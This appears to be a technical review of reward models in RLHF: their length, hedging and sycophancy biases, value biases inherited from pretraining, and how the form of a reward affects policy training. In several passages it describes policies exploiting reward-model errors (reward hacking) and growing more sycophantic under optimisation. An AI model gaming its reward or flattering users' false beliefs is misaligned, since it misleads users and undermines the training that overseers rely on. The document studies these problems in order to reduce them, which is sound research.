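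Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five explicit reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them close to the state of the art. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones, a concise one of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured the padded solutions. Several of the newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

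They also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged the hidden representations of padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector p of length 1. They then removed this direction from every hidden representation h. For a linear reward, the new score is

u · h − (p · h) · (u · p)

The subtracted term is the amount of padding the network encodes in an answer, multiplied by the weight the reward gives to padding. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, subtracting it lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For a newer Skywork model, which had penalised padding, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

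The same method reduced a bias against hedged answers. Before that, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour correct suggestions, apparently because the network encodes unwarranted and justified agreement in much the same way.

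### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Some preferences are present before a reward model is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open language models from Meta and Google. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the ranks of words that psychologists had listed as relating to agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, the bonds between people ("love", "friends").

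The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing instead of the best, so it is unlikely that each family gives certain words high rewards whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

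Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models give to these words, even before instruction tuning. They also compared the models token by token with the score

½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The log ratio has the same formula as an implicit reward, and the first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the result. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. Its score was lower than that of "Freedom" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

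To test how much preference data reduces these differences, they trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More pairs left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

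These runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so training the whole network might remove more of the inherited preference. But the gap was also large in two reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models used the text-generation loss that improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Christian and colleagues suggest that this loss may also preserve the base model's preferences, but they haven't tested this with everything else held equal.

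The one-step equation for the explicit form shows how reward models trained on identical data can learn different values. Suppose that, for some training pair, the inner product that determines how much an unseen answer's reward increases is 0.6 for "love" and 0.2 for "freedom" in one network, but 0.2 for "love" and 0.5 for "freedom" in another. The same training step then increases the reward for "love" more in the first network and the reward for "freedom" more in the second, although neither word appears in the pair. A reward computed from pretrained representations inherits whatever associations they contain, and the Bradley-Terry loss corrects an unwanted association only if some comparison contradicts it.

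### Form, data or base model?

Length bias seems to come mainly from the data, since balancing or curating the comparisons removed or even reversed it while the reward model's form stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues also note that length bias appears after both RLHF and DPO.

Sensitivity to rewording also depends on training. Wu and colleagues trained two explicit reward models from the same language model on the same scored answers. For the second, they added paraphrases of the answers and a penalty on the squared difference between the rewards of an answer and its paraphrase. Averaged over all rewrites, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on RewardBench's chat pairs and from 20.7 to 15.8 on its reasoning pairs. But accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The drop from rewriting also shrank on the safety pairs, but the second model was less accurate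 there than the first even after the rewrites.

A reward model can learn sycophancy from its preference labels. *Reward models based on rubrics* take a very different form, scoring an answer by adding up weighted ratings of named behaviours. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), such a model learned to reward sycophancy from a Gemma model's preferences, although the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. Sycophancy also depends on the base model. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the same Skywork training pipeline but built on different language models, and they favoured the user's wrong answer in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases.

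The clearest weakness of the explicit form itself is that it has trouble telling nearly identical answers apart. Liu and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on the same four preference datasets, and the implicit models scored between 2.0 and 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench, depending on the dataset. But these scores are averages over all nine pairings of styles, so they don't show how much of the lead came from detecting small errors and how much from being less influenced by attractive formatting.

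It is still unclear how a reward model's form affects the values it inherits from its base model. An implicit reward model subtracts the score of its own reference model, so the base model's initial preference for "love" or "freedom" cancels at the start of training. Later updates still depend on pretrained representations, which could bring some of that preference back. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of existing language models but didn't train implicit reward models on the same preference comparisons, which would settle the question.

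## How do other ways of computing a reward compare?

According to the one-step analysis, an implicit reward model depends on wording because its score passes through a softmax over the answer's own tokens. A generative reward model can test this explanation because it also uses a softmax, but over the tokens of a verdict about the answer. If the explanation is right, a generative reward model should handle rewording about as well as an explicit one does.

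### Asking for a verdict

Lunjun Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple generative form. It adds a question to the prompt and answer, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward:

r(x, y) = P(Yes | I(x, y))

Here I(x, y) is the whole text, including the question. The training loss is

loss = −log P(Yes | I(x, y⁺)) − log P(No | I(x, y⁻))

This loss judges each answer separately. Raising both rewards by the same amount changes it, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would stay the same.

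Razin and colleagues worked out the one-step update for this form, again with a frozen network. Let I′, I⁺ and I⁻ be the texts for the unseen, chosen and rejected answers, and h′, h⁺ and h⁻ the hidden representations at the end of those texts. The update is

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · P(Yes | I′) · [γ⁺ · (h′ · h⁺) + γ⁻ · (h′ · h⁻)]

with the coefficients

γ⁺ = 1 − P(Yes | I′) − P(Yes | I⁺) + Σ_v P(v | I′) · P(v | I⁺)

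γ⁻ = −P(No | I′) − P(Yes | I⁻) + Σ_v P(v | I′) · P(v | I⁻)

These coefficients resemble ρ in the implicit form, but they contain only the probabilities of verdicts. The words of the answers affect the update only through the hidden representations. So "yes" and "certainly" don't compete when the model is judging them as answers, because it doesn't have to produce either.

The connection with the explicit form is even closer if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability. Let a, p and q be the probabilities of "Yes" for the unseen, chosen and rejected answers. The update then simplifies to

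Δr(x′, y′) ≈ 2η · a(1 − a) · h′ · [(1 − p) · h⁺ − q · h⁻]

When the model is undecided about both training answers, p and q are 0.5, and the update is η · a(1 − a) · h′ · (h⁺ − h⁻). This matches the explicit reward model's update apart from the scaling factor. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible verdicts, the probability of "Yes" ranks answers in the same order as the product (U_Yes − U_No) · h. The generative reward model is then an explicit one whose vector u is the difference between the "Yes" and "No" rows of the unembedding matrix. This vector starts from pretrained values instead of random ones, which might reduce feature distortion.

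Before training, a language model may not answer "Yes" or "No". Suppose it always gives some third token a probability of 0.9 and gives "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each. Then γ⁺ is about 1.7 and γ⁻ about 0.7, so both the chosen and the rejected answer raise the rewards of similar answers, though the chosen answer raises them more. The rejected answer raises them because the model is still learning to say "Yes" or "No".

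Razin and colleagues trained this form on the same data and six language models as the other two. It scored 100% on the paraphrases that agree or disagree with a statement. These are the average accuracies in the larger experiments:

| Training data | Type of test | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | in distribution | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | token-level shift | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
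| Chat | domain shift | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | in distribution | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | token-level shift | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | domain shift | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The generative form did about as well as the explicit one on reworded chat answers and much better than the implicit one on reworded mathematics. It was trained with a different loss from the other two, so the advantage on reworded answers doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry loss.

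It also shared the explicit form's main weakness, mathematics. After chat training, it ranked only 49.7% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 51.3% for the explicit form and 73.7% for the implicit form. On code, it ranked 78.6% correctly, between the other two forms. The update equations predict its similarity to the explicit form on reworded answers, but no theory yet explains why both failed on those mathematics pairs.

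### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges in that experiment gave their verdicts immediately. Many newer judges read two answers, write out their reasoning and name the better answer. The hidden representation before the verdict then also depends on the reasoning the model generated. The frozen-network analysis doesn't describe how training changes this reasoning, so the case for reasoning judges rests only on experiments.

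Reasoning usually makes judges more accurate. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to judge either with a one-token verdict or by reasoning first. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, it was 77.6% accurate with one-token verdicts and 84.2% accurate with reasoning. The largest gain was on RM-Bench, from 80.3% to 88.2%. But the reasoning mode had extra training by reinforcement learning, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. A combined version, which reasoned only when the first token's probabilities showed uncertainty, was 84.3% accurate and used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time.

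A judge that ranks answers well doesn't necessarily give useful scores for training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained explicit and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human comparisons, starting from the same Llama models. The generative models, which also learned from the annotators' written reasons, ranked answers much more accurately on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model.

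Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, but these generative judges only compare two answers at a time. The usual solution is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability that the new one wins as the reward. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, a language model trained this way scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 30.5% for one trained with an explicit reward model. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the language model trained with the generative judge did slightly worse on three other benchmarks, WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500.

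Wang and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the reasoning. Once the model has written reasoning that favors one answer, its probability of naming that answer is often close to 1, so a slightly better answer and a far better one can get almost the same reward.

Their solution is to make the reward proportional to the number of comparisons an answer wins. For each prompt, the language model writes eight answers, and the judge compares each with eight fixed reference answers. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 39.4% with the 8-billion-parameter judge. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts for every comparison raised it to 41.3%.

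The judge was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how its verdicts were converted into a reward. The method also took a lot of compute, with 64 comparisons per prompt, or 512 with voting. Part of the gain may come from having more reference answers. Converting an explicit reward model's scores into win counts too would help separate the effect of counting from that of the generative form.

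In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that more accurate judges of creative writing can even produce worse language models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit users' votes for stories, then trained smaller judges on its verdicts, which they treated as the truth. Judges that reasoned matched the large judge's verdicts more often than answer-only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

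Each small judge then supplied the preferences for online DPO, and the large judge compared stories from the resulting language models. The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. Answer-only judges led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings, and the exception had the smallest language model. Their average advantage over all eight settings was 126 points. In five settings, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

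It is hard to say whether reasoning caused the difference, because the judges were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The large judge was also an answer-only model, so it may have shared preferences with the small answer-only judges. Another language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the answer-only setup in 42, too close to half to settle the question. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only setup at its peak began with the same line.

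Comparing two checkpoints of the same reasoning judge avoids the difference in training method. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300. Training with the earlier checkpoint still produced the better language model, according to the large judge. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that further training may produce reasoning that suits the original stories but is less reliable on new ones.

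### A distribution instead of a single score

People often disagree about how good an answer is. If half of the raters give an answer 4 out of 4 and the other half give it 0, a single score of 2 matches nobody's opinion. Some reward models therefore keep the explicit form's hidden representation but replace the vector u with a head that outputs a distribution of rewards. A Gaussian head predicts a mean and a variance, so its distribution has only one peak. A quantile head predicts a fixed set of quantiles, such as the values below which 10%, 20% and 30% of the rewards lie.

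*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion head, which works like many image generators. The head starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in ten steps, guided by the hidden representation, to produce one possible set of ratings for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The reward model repeats this 32 times and averages the results.

The researchers compared the diffusion head with a scalar head that also predicts several qualities and with a quantile head. They say the training data and base model were matched, so only the head differed. Over six scores from five benchmarks, the diffusion head averaged 66.2, the scalar head 62.3 and the quantile head 64.1.

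Much of this lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion head scored 78.0, the scalar head 64.6 and the quantile head 61.1. Without RMB, the quantile head has the highest average at 64.7, followed by the diffusion head at 63.9 and the scalar head at 61.9. Judging by its name, the quantile model is based on Llama 3.1, while the diffusion model uses a Llama 3 network, so the two may not be perfectly matched. The same Llama 3 network with its original scalar head, trained on other data, averaged 64.3, so the choice of data can matter about as much as the choice of head.

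The distribution contains useful information beyond its average. The diffusion head produced separate clusters of rewards for 37.6% of answers when repeated human ratings of helpfulness differed by at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4, and for 55.5% when they differed by 2 or more. Uncertainty also helped to identify mistakes. When Wang and colleagues left out the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs whose two reward distributions overlapped most, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

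But sampling makes individual scores less reliable. On RewardBench 2, the diffusion head's accuracy was 56.5% with one sample and 65.6% with 32, whereas a scalar head needs only one calculation.

All these heads take the same single vector as input, so two paraphrases with identical vectors must get identical distributions of rewards. This follows from the form of the heads, whether or not the network is frozen. But the linear update equation and the max-margin theorem don't apply to a diffusion head, and no comparable theory predicts that it is more accurate than a scalar head.

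### How length enters a sum over tokens

Length bias in explicit reward models comes mainly from their training data. In a reward based on log-probability, length is also part of the formula. The simplest version of this reward leaves out the reference model and uses log π(y|x), a sum with one negative term per token. In this example, every token within an answer has the same probability:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
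|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.5 | −6.9 | −0.69 |
| Long | 20 | 0.6 | −10.2 | −0.51 |

The long answer's tokens are more probable, but its summed score is lower because it has twice as many tokens. Dividing by length reverses the ranking.

The ordinary implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so its terms can be positive or negative. The total is proportional to the average change per token times the answer's length. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 and β is 1, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 200-token answer gets 2. If training lowers each by 0.01, the rewards are −1 and −2. The formula therefore makes long answers' rewards more extreme, but not always higher.

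Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) divide by length in *SimPO*, a direct training method whose reward is

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The method leaves out the reference model, and its loss requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin.

Dividing by length turns the two double sums over tokens in the one-step update into averages. The coefficients ρ stay the same, so this removes the direct multiplication by length but not the sensitivity to wording.

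An average can also reward padding. If the short answer in the table gains ten filler tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its sum falls from −6.9 to −8.0, but its average rises from −0.69 to −0.40. Language models assign high probabilities to stock phrases, so adding them can raise the average without improving the answer.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues also trained language models with DPO and SimPO on the same comparisons. SimPO's length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than DPO's in all four settings. This small advantage may not come from dividing by length, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. The scores also measure the quality of the language models' answers, not the accuracy of the reward.

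### Rewards for individual steps

A solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine good steps and one mistake. A reward for the whole solution doesn't locate the mistake, and paying people to label every step is expensive. Razin and colleagues note that both main forms can score unfinished answers. An explicit reward model applies u to the hidden representation after each step, and an implicit one uses the log-probabilities of the tokens in that step:

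reward of a step = β · Σ log[π(token)/π_ref(token)]

where each probability depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The rewards of the steps add up to the reward of the whole answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this property in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* to get step rewards from a model trained only on labels for complete answers.

The running total has a precise meaning. After a partial answer s, it equals

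β · log(average of exp(r/β) over all ways the reference model might finish s)

where r is the implicit reward of the finished answer. The total is therefore a kind of forecast, which gives extra weight to the best endings.

For example, let β be 1, and suppose correct solutions have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1. If the reference model solves the problem about 27% of the time, the total starts at 0. A good first step that raises the chance of success to 50% brings the total to 0.43. A mistake in the second step that lowers the chance to 10% brings it down to −0.51, so the mistake has a reward of −0.94.

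*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME, applies the idea during reinforcement learning. It keeps training the implicit reward model on whether new solutions reach the right answer, and uses that model's token-level rewards to train the language model. Researchers still used the approach in 2026, for example in the token-level methods that Gao and colleagues described.

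The forecast is a mathematical identity, so it holds whether or not the final rewards are right. If an implicit reward model has learned to give complete answers higher rewards for certain words, its step rewards also favor those words. Training on complete answers also doesn't fully determine how the reward is divided between steps. If one reward model gives two steps of a training solution 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, the solution's total reward and loss are the same under both. Implicit bias then determines which division a model learns. Razin and colleagues compared rewards only for complete answers and left step-level rewards to future work.

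## What follows for reinforcement learning from a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning depends on how a reward model ranks answers, how far apart the rewards are, and which answers get the wrong rewards. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which reward model trains the better language model. With the judges of creative writing, a more accurate judge sometimes trained a worse language model.

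### Two rewards that rank alike

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods, which favour answers with above-average rewards. The simplest policy has one prompt and a separate adjustable score for each answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without the KL penalty, the score of answer y rises at the rate

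π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where V is the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy almost always writes A, B or C:

| Answer | Probability | Wide reward | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.333 | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.001 | −1 | −1 |

The wide and narrow rewards rank the four answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.2 with the wide reward and 0.007 with the narrow one.

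Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and V. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. Here it is about 0.24 for the wide reward and 0.0013 for the narrow one. They proved that the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of order

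(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. When the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are all small, so the policy is on a nearly flat surface and can't leave it quickly.

For policies with a separate score per answer, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one that singles out a good answer is fast. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example wrote D half the time, the narrow reward would have a variance of about 0.25. Best-of-N sampling, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

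Multiplying the narrow reward by 30 to compensate has drawbacks. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rescaling also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a limited sample of answers. In preliminary experiments by Razin, Wang and colleagues, rescaling didn't change the results.

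Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five reward models on data with different shares of the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the rewards had the same overall scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
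|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

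After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

### Does the explicit form train policies faster?

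Razin and colleagues measured the reward margins of their matched explicit and implicit models, dividing each by the standard deviation of that model's rewards on the test set:

| Training data | Type of test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | in distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| Chat | token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Chat | domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| Mathematics | in distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 |
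| Mathematics | token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| Mathematics | domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 |

The explicit form has the larger margin in every row. Larger margins between a policy's answers mean higher reward variance, so this supports the prediction that policy gradient makes faster progress with an explicit reward. But after chat training, the explicit form was less accurate under domain shift despite its larger margin, so it might push a policy in the wrong direction more quickly.

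The margins are also only indirect evidence about variance. They come from the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset, which may differ much more than two answers from one policy. Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the comparison. If every prompt has one answer with a reward of 1 and one with −1, the normalised margin is 2. Adding 2 to both rewards on half the prompts and subtracting 2 on the other half lowers it to 0.89. These shifts don't change the policy gradient, because a constant for each prompt cancels in r(y) − V. Part of the gap between the two forms could come from such constants.

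No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction by training policies on matched reward models of both forms. The closest is *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), which adds the implicit reward of a DPO model at every token during training with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. This method matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data. A control version kept the token rewards but subtracted their sum at the last token, so the total was just the explicit reward. The paper concludes that the gain doesn't come mainly from replacing the explicit reward with the implicit one, which suggests that it comes largely from spreading the reward over tokens. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) argues that these token rewards depend too much on the probability the DPO model assigns to each token, and that the reference model can introduce outliers.

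A direct test would train policies from the same starting point on each form of reward model and measure the reward variance on each policy's own answers during training. An independent judge would also need to score the final answers, because a rise in the training reward could come from reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

### Errors that hurt and errors that help

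A wrong reward has little effect if the policy rarely produces the answer, because the answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues proved this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) for a softmax policy with one prompt and exact gradients. Unless the answer is one of the best, an error is also usually harmless when the answer's reward is still below the policy's average, because training then makes the answer less likely anyway.

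Some errors in the reward model even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, with the rest spread over many bad answers. The average reward is then −0.44. The policy's score for each answer changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.3 · 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 · 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one, so the best answer loses probability despite its higher reward. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 too, only the best answer's score rises.

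Shang and colleagues proved that the delay caused by a mediocre answer grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability p shrinks. Escaping from the mediocre answer takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while reaching the best answer directly takes at most order 1/p. For a p of one in a million, the guaranteed slowdown is only about a factor of 3, ignoring constants. The result assumes that raising one answer's score doesn't affect another's. If the two answers have similar features, the policy may move from the mediocre answer to the best one more easily.

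The best-known harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest reward, which leads to reward hacking. Giving a bad answer a middling reward can also do harm if the policy produces that answer often, because the policy may keep producing it instead of learning a better one.

The implicit form's errors on reworded answers could therefore help or hurt training. Scoring a paraphrase of an excellent answer too low would slow training if the policy often writes that paraphrase, but scoring a paraphrase of a mediocre answer too low might speed it up. Nobody has sorted the two forms' errors by their effect on training, so we can't predict from their difference in accuracy how the resulting policies would differ.

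Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

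They also tested partial credit on prompts with two formal requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for Qwen3-1.7B, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only full success could teach both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both methods tended to work. These rewards came from rules, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't test learned reward models.

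### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study what happens when a reward slightly favours answers that agree with a user's false belief. Since the optimal policy under the KL penalty scales each answer's probability by exp(r/β), the odds of an agreeing answer change as follows:

new odds = old odds · m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

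Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than every non-agreeing one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 54% with β = 0.1, 76% with β = 0.05, and 98% with β = 0.02. The same formula applies to any property that a reward slightly favours, including the value biases that reward models inherit from pretraining.

When β is large, whether agreement becomes more or less common depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few extreme rewards can reverse the result. Suppose 99% of agreeing answers get a reward of −0.1, 1% get 1, and all other answers get 0. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward. Agreement becomes rarer with β = 1 but much more common with β = 0.1, where the few answers with a reward of 1 dominate m₁.

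Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt towards agreement to the labels. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry rule, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of a judge choosing the agreeing answer are positive. This condition can fail even if judges choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the average log-odds are slightly negative. The analysis lets the reward take any value, so the form of the reward doesn't affect the result. With limited data, the form could still affect how the tilt spreads to new prompts.

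To see how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. They instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a different language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

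Whenever β · log(m₁/m₀) is positive, subtracting it from the reward of agreeing answers keeps sycophancy at its starting level. In the example with the constant advantage, this penalty is exactly 0.1. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty changes the optimal policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a policy with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling with a similar penalty. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

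### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A penalty on one property changes which answers get the highest rewards, so other properties can change too. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an explicit Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
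| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the change in both. It didn't change accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU or significantly affect sycophancy. The explanation is less certain. Reward models often give confident answers higher scores, and leaving out hedges saves tokens, but shorter answers may also be less accurate simply because they leave less room for reasoning.

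A test on a fixed set of answers can fail to detect the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many AlpacaEval prompts, one published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models then tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one, whichever direction the original had. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true rewards are known. The same corrected reward can help one starting policy and harm another.

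### Choosing and checking a reward

Much of this evidence comes from policies with at most 3 billion parameters, and several experiments used another reward model as the truth. With that limit, the results support the following advice to different degrees:

| Advice | Status |
|---|---|
| Measure reward variance on the policy's own answers as well as accuracy | Tested; the combination predicted early gains across six reward models |
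| Include the policy's own answers in the reward model's training data | Tested; larger shares gave higher variance and better accuracy on those answers |
| Train the reward model to produce larger margins | Predicted to speed up reinforcement learning |
| Choose the explicit form for its larger margins | Predicted; no matched test with policies |
| Ignore ranking errors that are unlikely to attract the policy | Tested; usually a better predictor than accuracy, but still a weak one |
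| Give low rewards to mediocre answers that the policy writes often | Proved for a simple policy and tested with rule-based rewards; predicted for learned ones |
| Penalise agreement just enough to stop it increasing | Predicted; others have tested a similar penalty with best-of-N sampling |
| After correcting a bias, check the length, confidence and sycophancy of policies from at least two starting models | The failure it guards against is tested; the benefit of the full procedure is predicted |

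## What follows for direct preference methods?

DPO uses one language model as both the implicit reward model and the policy, so changing an answer's implicit reward changes how likely the model is to write that answer. If training raises the reward by β, the answer becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely. An error in the implicit reward therefore changes the policy directly, whereas in RLHF a reward model's error affects the policy only when reinforcement learning acts on it.

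The one-step analysis gives two predictions about what a DPO model will write. First, training should favour the exact words of the chosen answers over paraphrases, and may even make some paraphrases less likely, because the coefficient ρ is often negative for competing words. Second, answers absent from the data will also become more or less likely, in ways not specified by any comparison.

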